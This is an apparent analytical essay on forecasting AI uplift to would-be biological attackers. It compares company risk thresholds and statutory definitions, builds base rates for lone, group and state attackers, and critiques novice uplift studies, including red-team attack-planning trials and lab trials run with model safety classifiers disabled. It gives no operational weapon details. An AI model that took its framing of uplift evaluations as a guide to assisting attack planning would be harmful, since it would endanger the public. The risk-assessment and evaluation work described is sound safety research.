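That framework described two attackers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* quotes the old definition, under which a model was High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat, or if it gave enough help for anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a CBRN threat. The answer to a question about a model's score therefore depended on whether the model sufficiently helped either of two very different people, each with a very different task.

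The question opened in December 2024, and OpenAI replaced the framework four months later. It moved the expert from High to Critical, kept people with basic training in High, and added the 2021 baseline to the definition of High. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics without thresholds, so it could no longer report "High on CBRN".

Binksmith and colleagues had asked forecasters the same question in a survey with 421 respondents. In May 2025 they wrote that it would resolve AMBIGUOUS, because OpenAI now tracked these risks differently. But the organisers and Epoch AI listed the answer as YES when they published the results. Epoch AI explained that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the bar for helping non-experts.

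Both resolutions are defensible. The new definition of High is close to the second half of the old one, so a model that meets it arguably satisfies the question. The words "or higher" would also have covered a model that helped experts with novel threats, which is now a route to Critical. But forecasters had made predictions about a category that no longer existed, and a resolver who applied the criteria strictly would have had no source for the answer. One sentence explaining how to resolve the question if OpenAI changed its framework would have prevented the disagreement.

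The median respondent gave a 30% chance of YES. On Metaculus, the community prediction from nine forecasters was 40%, and a later Metaculus page shows 10%. We can't tell from these forecasts whether people doubted that AI would become capable enough or that the old category would survive, and only the first doubt is about uplift.

Many respondents argued that models would struggle to come up with truly novel threats, and doubted that AI would help non-experts enough. Epoch AI thinks they were right about novel threats, but the question was decided by the help AI gives non-experts, and Epoch AI concludes that they underestimated biological uplift. I would be inclined to agree if OpenAI had demonstrated the uplift in a trial.

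The company's first High declarations were precautionary, so the YES alone is weak evidence. Epoch AI's better evidence is a separate study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated uplift.

A second question, Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved the* (2025), covers the new biological and chemical category and asks for the dates of High and Critical. Its one forecaster put High in April 2026 and Critical in August 2027. Both the attacker and the weapon change between the two levels, from a novice with a known threat to an expert (or no human at all) with a novel one, so the sixteen months between the dates are hard to interpret as the time AI takes to go from dangerous to very dangerous. The forecast in *AI and Biological Risk* is easier to interpret because it keeps the weapon fixed. In that forecast, AI supports experts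 in developing novel biological weapons by late 2026 and novices by early 2028, whereas OpenAI's scale puts the novice first.

The second Metaculus question stays open until 2041, and its definitions are unlikely to last that long. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Much of the framework dates back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI still judged Astra under the existing framework two weeks after Constantin's report. Anyone who opens a question on "High" or "Critical" now should copy the framework's wording and its date into the resolution criteria.

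### What the laws describe

Statutes change less often than company policies, which makes them attractive to question writers. They are less helpful about the attacker.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, defines catastrophic risk partly by the help a model gives. The definition covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, by providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. "Expert-level" describes the assistance, and the law doesn't require the person who receives it to be an expert or a novice. A hurried resolver could easily look for an expert attacker, or assume the attacker must be a novice because an expert wouldn't need the help. The law's cyber provision concerns a model that acts without meaningful human oversight, so there may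 be no human attacker to define.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, similarly defines critical harm by its scale (at least 100 victims or $1 billion in damage) and its cause, such as the creation or use of a CBRN weapon, without describing who creates or uses the weapon. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law, so a question should cite the amended text.

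The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps companies comply with the AI Act, refers to "malicious actors". The term specifies the actors' intent but not their skill or resources. The Code covers models that significantly lower the barriers to entry for such actors and models that significantly increase the impact they can achieve. Lower barriers matter most to people who couldn't otherwise attempt an attack, and greater impact to those who already could. A question that resolves on the Code's definition therefore covers everyone from novices to states, and uplift to any of them could resolve it YES.

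Companies also keep their legal duties separate from their voluntary thresholds. Anthropic's 2026 policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, and the company addresses SB 53's definition in separate documents. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for specific regulatory obligations, alongside its Preparedness Framework. A company could report a catastrophic risk under California's definition, which has a threshold of 50 victims, even if no model had reached Critical or CB-2. Anyone writing a question that uses a phrase like "catastrophic risk" needs to say whose definition applies and specify the attacker, because the legal definitions don't.

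## Base rates for each kind of attacker

A question that describes its attacker precisely can still be hard to forecast, because forecasters also need to know how often such attackers already succeed. No lone attacker has caused an epidemic, so forecasters have to build that base rate from a chain of estimates. For organised groups, they can count a handful of cases. State programmes are better documented, though the records sometimes become available only decades later.

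### Building a rate for lone attackers

Righetti's estimates of laboratory success for biology PhDs, bachelor's graduates in science and technology subjects (STEM) and others are one step in a longer calculation, which gives the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. It covers only people who could afford the equipment. For each group, Righetti multiplies five numbers:

- how many people there are
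- the share who could do the laboratory step
- the share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the police
- how many per million try in a given year
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic

The AI case assumes future systems that can coach people in the laboratory and help them plan the attack. In the table below, an arrow marks a change from the case without AI to the case with AI. The last two rows are products of the rounded entries above them.

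| | Biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Tries per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of an epidemic after release | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.04% → 0.87% | 0.01% → 0.26% |
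| Share of the total | 70% → 18% | 23% → 63% | 8% → 19% |

Take the PhDs without AI. Of 150,000 people, 30,000 could do the laboratory step and about 20,000 of those could also carry out the rest of the attack. If 0.3 per million try each year, that makes 0.006 releases a year, and a fifth of those become epidemics, which gives 0.12%. (Strictly, this is an expected number of epidemics, but at such low values it is practically the same as a probability.)

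The three groups together total 0.17% a year without AI and 1.4% with it, while Righetti reports 0.15% and 1.05%. Part of the gap comes from the operational row, where the summary table lists 33% for the two less trained groups and the detailed tables list 26%. Using 26% gives totals of 0.16% and 1.14%. The remaining gap is expected, because Righetti ran 100,000 simulations with a range for each input, and their result needn't equal the product of the central values.

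The operational row also has a misleading label. The summary table labels it as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped", which would make 67% the failure rate for PhDs. But a more detailed table calls the same quantity a success rate, and Righetti explains that PhDs get the higher figure because they seem better able to overcome the obstacles. The baseline total is 0.17% on either reading, so it can't be used to detect the mistake. With AI, the failure reading gives 2.4%, more than twice what Righetti reports. Taking the label literally would also misattribute the baseline risk, with 48% coming from STEM bachelors and only 36% from PhDs.

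All of these numbers are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range runs from 0.02% to 1.4% a year without AI and from 0.15% to nearly 13% with it. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, gave median estimates of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. These medians are some reassurance, but the reviewers had read Righetti's draft before answering, and some of their individual ranges didn't overlap.

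### Why one population can't borrow another's rate

Dividing each group's yearly risk by its size gives a rate per person. Without AI, the rate is about 8 epidemics per year per billion PhDs, 0.02 per billion STEM bachelors and 0.0007 per billion others. A PhD is about 400 times as likely as a STEM bachelor to cause an epidemic, because a PhD is ten times as likely to try, 20 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and twice as likely to succeed outside it.

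A forecaster who applied the PhDs' rate to the 20 million STEM bachelors would estimate a 16% chance of an epidemic every year, instead of 0.04%. The graduate students in many uplift questions fall between the two groups, so their rate could be anywhere within that factor of 400. To get a usable base rate for them, a question writer needs separate estimates of their skill and their numbers.

The ratio between the groups also falls in these estimates, from 400 without AI to about 37 with it. AI doubles the risk from PhDs and multiplies the risk from STEM bachelors by 22, so a forecaster who estimated the overall effect of AI from PhDs alone would miss most of it.

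Some of that increase comes from more people trying rather than from greater ability. Righetti doubles the rate of trying for STEM bachelors and others, reasoning that more people might attempt an attack if they knew AI had made success much more likely. Without this change, the total with AI would be 0.8% rather than 1.4%, so nearly half of the increase depends on the assumption. It is plausible, but an uplift trial can't test it because the researchers choose who takes part. A question about uplift should hold the rate of trying fixed, but one about the number of attacks should let it vary, so its forecasters need a view on motivation as well as on AI.

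The operational success rate in the model also covers only people who have already managed the laboratory step, and Righetti expects them to be more capable than the average person with the same degree. An AI laboratory coach would let less capable people through, which should lower the rate, while AI help with planning should raise it. Righetti assumes that the two effects roughly cancel and leaves the row unchanged. So a rate measured for the right population today may be wrong for the same population once it has AI.

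### The reference-class problem

A reference class is the set of past events that a forecaster treats as comparable to the one in question. Every event belongs to many such classes, and they can have very different rates. Righetti's estimates of how many STEM bachelors try each year show how bad this can get:

| Reference class | Tries per million people per year | How Righetti uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
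| Past plots with unconventional weapons | About 0.01 | Estimate |
| Plots to assassinate US presidents | About 0.1 | Estimate |
| Extreme beliefs, combined with how often people act on them | 0.00002–0.01 | Lower bound |
| Survey of experts and forecasters | 0.01–100 | Upper bound |

Righetti settles on 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3.

The first row depends on a judgement about motives. Righetti reviewed past cases and counts roughly two in thirty years in which a science graduate might have pursued an epidemic weapon if one had been within reach. That is a reasonable way to estimate intent, but no one in the count made such an attempt.

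In the assassination row, Righetti divides 32 plots since the Second World War by 400 million person-years, but Americans have lived well over ten billion person-years in that time. Dividing by all Americans gives less than 0.003 plots per million person-years, a small fraction of the rate in the table. Righetti may mean only that attempts at epidemic terrorism are about as numerous as those plots, despite coming from a smaller population, but that would be a guess about the number of attempts rather than an observed rate.

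The reference classes for operational success range from presidential assassins, who injured their target in 2 of 32 plots, to sophisticated thieves, who succeeded in 18 of 23 high-value heists. Righetti considers the first rate too pessimistic, because presidents have exceptional protection, and the second too optimistic, because the thieves had better resources. In the text, Righetti then raises the rate for novices from about 20% to 50%, but the tables use 26%. At 50%, the yearly risk with AI would be about 2%, nearly double the reported figure.

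The attacker's attributes, as given in the question, are the best guide to a reference class. If the question is about untrained people working alone at home, matching past cases on training and facilities should take priority over matching them on ideology or press coverage. Few cases usually match closely, so it helps to calculate the rate from both a narrow class and a broad one, and to treat the difference as part of the uncertainty.

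### Plots, uses and a count of zero

Forecasters can count recorded cases of smaller attacks. Gupta and colleagues use POICN, a database of incidents in which non-state actors pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It contains 89 biological plots with an apparent intent to release an agent. Someone used the agent in 23 of them. Four of those caused at least ten casualties, and none caused 100 or more.

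These figures have different denominators from Righetti's. The 26% is the share of plots that led to use, so it applies only to people who are already plotting. Multiplying it by 20 million people with STEM bachelor's degrees would give a false estimate of millions of attacks. To estimate attacks from a number of people, a forecaster also needs the number of plots per person per year, which POICN's totals don't include.

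The base rate also depends on what counts as a plot. Gupta and colleagues exclude vague "protoplots", such as a laptop containing information about pathogens with no other sign of a plan, and cases in which someone possessed a weapon only to make threats. Righetti uses another database, which counts attempts to obtain a weapon. In that database, 26 of 130 biological attempts (20%) succeeded. Nobody can use a weapon without obtaining it, so a use rate of 26% and an acquisition rate of 20% can't both describe the same set of attempts.

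Many plots never become public. Public records contain about eight US incidents involving one toxin this century, or 0.3 a year, while some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year had such intentions. Abandoned plans are easier to miss than successful attacks, so missing plots make the rate of trying look too low and the success rate per plot look too high. If there were really 890 biological plots instead of 89, and the count of 23 uses were complete, each plot would be a tenth as likely to succeed and the expected number of attacks wouldn't change, so a forecaster who corrects one of these rates for secrecy has to correct the other.

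A record of zero mass-casualty attacks puts an upper limit on the probability that a plot causes one. If each of *n* independent plots has a probability *p* of causing one, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a zero at least 5% of the time is roughly 3/*n*. This limit is about 3.3% per plot for the 89 plots and about 12% per use for the 23 uses. The record is therefore compatible with one biological use in eight causing at least 100 casualties.

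None of the 23 biological uses caused 100 or more casualties, but that also doesn't show that biological uses are less likely than chemical ones to do so. Of the 214 chemical uses in POICN, 11 (5%) caused that many. If the true rate for biological uses were the same, there would still be a 30% chance of finding none in 23.

The zero depends on what the database includes. In 1984, members of the Rajneesh movement, a religious group in the US state of Oregon, deliberately made about 750 people ill with a biological agent. Nobody died, but the attack was clearly a biological use with more than 100 casualties, so the count can be zero only if the database starts later or defines its cases more narrowly. Adding this case would raise the observed rate from 0% to about 4% of uses.

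Gupta and colleagues use these historical rates as bars that AI-assisted plans must exceed to count as reliable. For biological mass casualties they set the bar at 4%, based on the four plots with ten or more casualties. The plans scored 2.6% and fell below it. A common rule for small samples, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, and it would put the bar at 1.1%, which the plans would have passed. (They would still have failed the separate test for delivering the weapon, with 7% against a bar of 26%.)

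The bars also use base rates from POICN, which covers non-state actors in general, whereas the plans came from participants playing a lone attacker with $7,500. This mismatch may matter little for biological weapons, since in Righetti's database lone actors obtained one in 10 of 48 attempts and everyone else in 16 of 82, about 20% for both. Across all unconventional weapons, however, lone actors succeeded in 26% of attempts and everyone else in 49%. A pooled bar is therefore probably too high for lone attackers with other weapons, and a model could pass the safety test because its users did worse than organised groups.

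When a kind of attack has never happened, the estimate of its yearly rate depends on the period a forecaster chooses. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which participants predicted biological attacks by states and by non-state actors separately. There had been no suspected non-state biological attack with 1,000 or more deaths. A century without one is compatible with a rate of up to 3% a year. If only the last thirty years are relevant, because few people had the necessary technology before then, the limit is 10%. The median forecaster with a strong record expected one such attack by 2050, and the median biorisk expert expected two, or about 4% and 7% a year. Both rates are above the limit based on a century but below the limit based on thirty years.

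### Organised groups

There are too few relevant cases of groups for a success rate to mean much. The Rajneesh movement and Aum Shinrikyo both tried to use biological agents, and neither killed anyone with them. Zero deadly attacks by two groups is compatible with a success rate of up to 78% per group. The two groups also had little in common. Aum spent tens of millions of dollars and wanted mass death, while the Rajneesh attack was a cheap attempt to influence a local election. A question about well-funded groups can use only Aum, which raises the upper limit to 95%.

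The evidence about how long groups avoid arrest is better. According to figures that Righetti cites, lone attackers in the United States went an average of 1,900 days from their first preparatory act to their arrest, while terrorist groups went 370. Half of the groups were caught within a year, compared with a fifth of the lone attackers. Most of these people were planning conventional attacks, so the figures may not carry over exactly to other kinds. But they suggest that applying lone attackers' operational success rate to a group will overstate the group's chances, particularly if the project takes years. A group's greater skill and money raise its chances, however, and no data show which effect is larger.

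Groups may also differ in how often they try. Al-Qaeda had an income of around $30 million a year, enough for a serious programme, yet both it and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person. One likely reason is that a contagious disease would also kill people on their own side. A lone attacker has fewer people to protect. Since the best-funded groups apparently chose not to pursue epidemic weapons, we can learn a lot from their history about intent but almost nothing about whether they would have succeeded. Even if AI raised a group's chance of success from 50% to 90%, there would still be no epidemic attacks as long as no group wanted to attempt one.

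Forecasters can at least avoid counting the same evidence twice. Deaths from bioterrorism are a poor measure of what groups can do, because there were only nine between 1970 and 2019, and five came from the 2001 letter attacks, for which investigators suspected a lone expert. Those five deaths belong in the base rate for trained individuals with access to a laboratory, not in the rates for groups or novices.

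### State programmes

"Biological weapons programme" can mean one that exists, one that is growing or one that kills people. The tournament that Williams describes had separate questions about existence and use. The median expert expected about ten countries to be thought to have active programmes by 2050, but only 1.4 state attacks with at least 1,000 deaths before then. The median forecaster with a strong record expected seven programmes and one attack. If the number of programmes stayed constant, both forecasts would imply about one such attack per 200 programme-years.

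A state with a programme this year will probably have one next year, so the useful rates are how often states start programmes and how often they end them. Counting each year of a long programme as a new event would greatly exaggerate how often states decide to start one.

Whether a programme exists is also hard to observe. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s and secretly continued its programme, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992. Questions about existence can use official compliance reports, such as the one the US State Department publishes each year, but these contain one government's assessment of other countries. A new finding may mean that a country has started a programme, or that analysts have learned about an old one. The question should therefore ask about the report's finding, name the edition, and quote the wording that counts, since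 "has a programme" and "may not be complying with the treaty" are different findings. Forecasters in the tournament instead predicted what share of an expert panel would agree that a country had a programme. This also measures opinion, so a forecast of 80% agreement doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that the programme exists.

Expansion needs its own base rate because a programme can grow greatly without changing the answer to either of the other questions. The Soviet programme, for example, expanded after the treaty, with no confirmed use in war. The denominator is programme-years, and the question has to define what counts as expansion, such as a new facility or a doubling of staff. Outsiders rarely see such changes when they happen, so the base rate will come mostly from programmes that have ended and whose records have become public, and these may differ from the ones still running.

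The use of biological weapons has the clearest record and the fewest cases. For attacks that killed 1,000 or more people, forecasters in the tournament usually counted one case by a state in the twentieth century, Japan's use of biological weapons against China during the Second World War. One case in a hundred years suggests a rate of 1% a year, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.03% to nearly 6%. Some teams added earlier events, such as colonial use of disease against Indigenous peoples, which adds cases but also lengthens the period being counted. Others disagreed about whether to include attempts and suspected cases.

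The size of a programme is a poor guide to whether a state will use it. In the 1970s, Rhodesia's chemical and biological programme killed hundreds of people, according to Righetti, while the far larger Soviet one has no confirmed wartime use. (Rhodesia is also awkward to classify. No country formally recognised its government, so under the tournament's definition it would have been a non-state actor.)

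AI could affect these three rates very differently. If it mainly helps existing programmes work faster, that uplift could be dangerous, but it wouldn't add a country to a compliance report or cause an attack before most forecasting questions close. Question writers interested in uplift to states should therefore ask about the speed or output of existing programmes, though the base rate for this will be much less certain than the one for use.

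## Studies of novices and the attackers they represent

Base rates leave out the effect of AI, so forecasters also need uplift studies, and the largest public ones recruited novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer ("in silico"). Among the studies mentioned earlier, Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a small pilot with novices at Los Alamos, a US national laboratory, and Gupta and colleagues had novices write attack plans for experts to grade.

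All four studies compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with ordinary internet search.

| Study | Participants | Task | Time | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people with at most two weeks' laboratory experience | Three core laboratory tasks | 39 sessions of four hours | 5.2% finished all three with AI, 6.6% without |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 people with no laboratory experience | One harmless laboratory procedure | About three days, with two attempts | 4 of 5 finished with AI, 3 of 5 without |
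| Zhang and colleagues | 57 self-described biology novices | Questions and coding problems | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Over 17% correct with AI, about 5% without |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 planning teams with limited coursework | A written attack plan | Six hours for a new plan | Material uplift for radiological plans only |

### Who counted as a novice

The four teams agreed that a novice lacks experience, but they measured experience differently. Hong and colleagues allowed at most two weeks of hands-on work in the relevant laboratory techniques and set no limit on education. Of their participants, 81% were undergraduates, seven had master's degrees and none had a doctorate. Half came from biological subjects, so many had probably read about techniques they had never tried.

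Romero-Severson and colleagues accepted only people who had never worked in a biology laboratory, but they recruited from the staff of Los Alamos, where a biology novice may well be an accomplished physicist.

Zhang and colleagues recruited people who reported having little or no experience with complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds in fields such as English, film and psychology. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program in Python. Some participants had already worked on evaluating language models, so they knew far more about AI than a typical biology novice.

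Gupta and colleagues were the only ones to require some knowledge, through the minimum of one relevant course described earlier (except in nuclear scenarios).

Consider three invented applicants. The table ignores the requirement to work at Los Alamos, and the last column uses the biology rules.

| Applicant | Hong | Romero-Severson | Zhang | Gupta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English graduate who never took a science course | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
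| Biology major about to graduate, with a month in a laboratory | No | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Theoretical biologist with a doctorate and no laboratory experience | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No |

The last applicant poses the biggest problem, because Righetti would class someone with a relevant PhD as highly skilled. Hong and colleagues enrolled no one like this, so their result is unaffected. But a question writer who borrows their admission rule should add a limit on education, because a later study using the same rule might enroll someone like this.

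### Results from the laboratory

Active Site's participants worked through the summer of 2025 in a fully equipped laboratory. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They worked alone and could repeat a task as often as they liked, but they couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help. The materials were harmless, and the tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus.

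All participants had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to the AI arm (77 people) or the internet arm (76 people). The AI arm could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) switched off. The internet arm had no access to AI, including the AI summaries in search results.

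The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Some of the percentages below are calculated from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring small volumes (preliminary) | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 points | 1.05 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 points | 1.25 |
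| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 points | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 points | 1.54 |
| Measuring genetic material (follow-up) | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 points | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

Four people completed the core tasks with AI and five without it. This gives no evidence that AI helped, and only weak evidence that it didn't, because just nine people succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates, with AI to without, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

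The interval for the difference is more informative. It runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points, which excludes the ten-point gain that Righetti, who is also one of the trial's senior authors, used to define a capable AI laboratory coach. The trial would therefore support a NO on a question about whether AI had raised these participants' success rate by ten points, but it would leave open whether AI had doubled the rate.

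The trial had little statistical power because both arms did worse than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters were also too optimistic. At the success rate observed in the internet arm, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimates that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. (The interval for the main measure has the same upper limit by coincidence.) For the core sequence of three tasks, the model estimates a multiplier of only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing the single-task figure would overstate this effect, giving 2.9. One likely reason is that most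 people failed at assembling DNA, a step where AI didn't help.

AI users also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had a higher success rate at 21 of them. The AI arm also learned to grow cells about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of AI users succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the others, a statistically significant difference. These people may better represent a determined attacker, who wouldn't drop out. But attendance happens after random assignment, so the two groups may differ in ways that randomization would otherwise have balanced. This was also one of several secondary comparisons.

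Participants' opinions would have been a poor substitute for these measurements. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

The Los Alamos pilot had the opposite problem, a task that was too easy. Five people had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the AI users and one of the others finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, four AI users and three of the others had finished, and a chemical test confirmed the product for three AI users and two of the others. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still lead by at least as much as it did on the first attempt about a quarter of the time.

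Experts also helped participants who were stuck, which no lone attacker could count on. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore warn against treating the control group's success as typical. They recommend choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, to leave room for uplift. That works well if AI makes a large difference, but if the difference is small, both groups' success rates end up near zero and the researchers learn little, as happened at Active Site.

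They also suggest basing the size of the AI group on the attacker's persistence. For a dedicated attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, they would start with at least 100 participants, to catch successes that occur about 1% of the time. A group of 100 would still have a 37% chance of producing no successes at that rate.

### Results at a computer

Zhang and colleagues used eight tests. Six were sets of questions, and the ten people without a science background answered all of them over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other two consisted of longer coding problems, and most of the 47 programmers did one problem each, with or without AI.

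Across the tests, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio too, because that reading best fits the two accuracy figures.

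The question sets involved close to 400 planned attempts by only ten novices. The number of questions is reasonable, but another ten novices might use AI quite differently.

Novices using AI beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, and the experts might have caught up with more time. So we can't conclude from these scores that AI gave the novices an expert's ability.

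Language models also often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%. Novices could have scored much higher by copying the model's answers, and many apparently lost points by not doing so. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred to the models tended to score better.

Gupta and colleagues asked for a complete plan instead of an answer. They invited more than 7,000 people and checked over 2,000 registrations by hand, which left 527 "usable red teams". Elsewhere they describe the 527 as participants, and the group sizes in their results add up to 531. Whether these were teams or individuals matters because a team of several people would be a poor model of a lone attacker. The recruitment procedure deals with individuals, which suggests each "team" was one person.

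One group planned with AI and another without it. A third group planned without AI on the first day and revised their plans with AI on the second. This design separates AI's effect on writing a plan from its effect on improving one. Each plan received four to six assessments from experts who didn't know whether the planner had used AI.

Gupta and colleagues called an uplift material only if the same measure passed their tests of size and significance in both comparisons. Radiological plans met this standard, but biological, nuclear and chemical plans did not. During revision, chemical plans improved on operational measures but not on technical ones.

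A model that helped people write new plans but not revise old ones would fail this strict standard. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. The biological result therefore supports answering NO to "Did the model provide material uplift?" under these rules, but it doesn't settle whether the model helped at all.

Good instructions didn't guarantee uplift either. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, yet only the radiological plans showed material uplift. A question about the quality of a model's answers could therefore resolve differently from one about what novices do with them.

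The radiological finding also applies only to a version of the model that the company tested before release. The developers then changed its training and its content filters, and when they repeated the tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. A question about released models shouldn't resolve YES based on the first result.

### Why one study found a large gain and the other didn't

Like Hong and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues studied biology novices and compared AI with internet search. The two studies also used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Differences between the participants may partly explain why the results differed, particularly since some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience of testing AI. But the task, measure and duration also differed, so nobody can tell from these two studies how much of the difference in results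 is due to the participants.

Uplift probably depends heavily on the task. A language model can answer a written question for its user, but it can't do physical lab work such as pipetting. In Active Site's study, people in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't catch. In the DNA task, they often suggested wrong sequences and materials, so although AI users made their first request for materials sooner, they were no more likely to request the right ones.

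Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between laboratory results and written tests. First, experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or whether to believe the reply. Second, their participants didn't use the models as effectively as they could have. Some barely used them, and 40% never uploaded an image for the AI to analyse. Heavier users didn't do significantly better at growing cells, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple link between use and success. This is weak evidence, because the estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with a substantial benefit from heavier use.

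The results within Zhang and colleagues' study also show how much the task can matter. Their programmers scored 78% with AI and 17% without it on one coding problem, while on another both groups scored zero. On the longest problem, which concerned virology, AI users scored 53% and the others 58%. All these people came from the same pool of recruits, so differences in population are an unlikely explanation for a gain that ranges from nearly fivefold to nothing. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI didn't help with the virology problem because everyone had received the key scientific paper, which removed the need to search for it. (They had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, which complicates the scores.)

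The measures differ too. Zhang and colleagues scored each question separately, while at Active Site the same person had to succeed at three tasks to count as a success. The published intervals also use different scales, and they overlap slightly when converted to the same one. Zhang and colleagues' interval is an odds ratio between 2.63 and 6.87, which corresponds to a plain ratio between about 2.4 and 5.3 from a starting accuracy of 5%. Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical task is already a plain ratio and ends at 2.62.

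The effect of duration is harder to predict. The internet arm had eight weeks to learn, and more than half of its members learned to grow cells, which left less room for AI to help. But AI users could also gain from extra time. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the scores of people with AI rose during most tests, while the scores of people without it hardly changed.

To isolate the effect of the population, researchers would have to give different kinds of novice the same task, time limit and measure. Hong and colleagues made a limited comparison of this kind within their trial. They tested whether how much AI helped participants grow cells depended on their biology experience, and found no significant difference. But all the participants had little experience, and the estimate was imprecise.

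### Which attackers the participants resemble

All four studies come closest to the lone novice, but their participants had several advantages that a lone novice would probably lack.

First, Active Site's participants averaged about 115 on a test of non-verbal reasoning where the population average is 100, so the typical participant scored above roughly 84% of people. Only 127 participants took the test, at the end of the trial. Those with higher scores were more likely to succeed at growing cells, so an average novice would probably do worse, with or without AI. However, Hong and colleagues found no sign that reasoning ability changed how much AI helped.

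The half of participants who studied biological subjects come close to OpenAI's definition of a novice, and the third who studied other sciences, engineering or mathematics are closer to Anthropic's. The remaining 18% arguably fit neither.

Facilities are a larger difference. Both laboratory studies supplied the equipment and materials, whereas Righetti's non-expert attacker has a basic set-up at home. Active Site's participants therefore had the skills of Righetti's weakest class but facilities that only a stronger class might have. Hong and colleagues say their results don't show whether a novice could set up a working laboratory. They also gave participants separate tasks, so nobody had to carry out a whole project.

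Supplying materials probably raises success in both arms, but it could raise or lower the measured uplift. AI might be very useful for planning a laboratory, in which case the trial misses some of the uplift. Or the obstacles that the trial removes might stop nearly everyone in a real attempt, so that AI help with the laboratory work would make little difference.

The equipment used in a study can also change the result. In early tests at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no such button. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose equipment that matches what the attacker would have.

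Gupta and colleagues avoid some of these problems, because their participants had to plan within an attacker's budget and explain how they would get what they needed. But the participants only wrote plans, which no one tested, and a grader's estimate that a step would succeed is still an opinion. The study most closely matches an attacker at the planning stage, with some coursework and little money.

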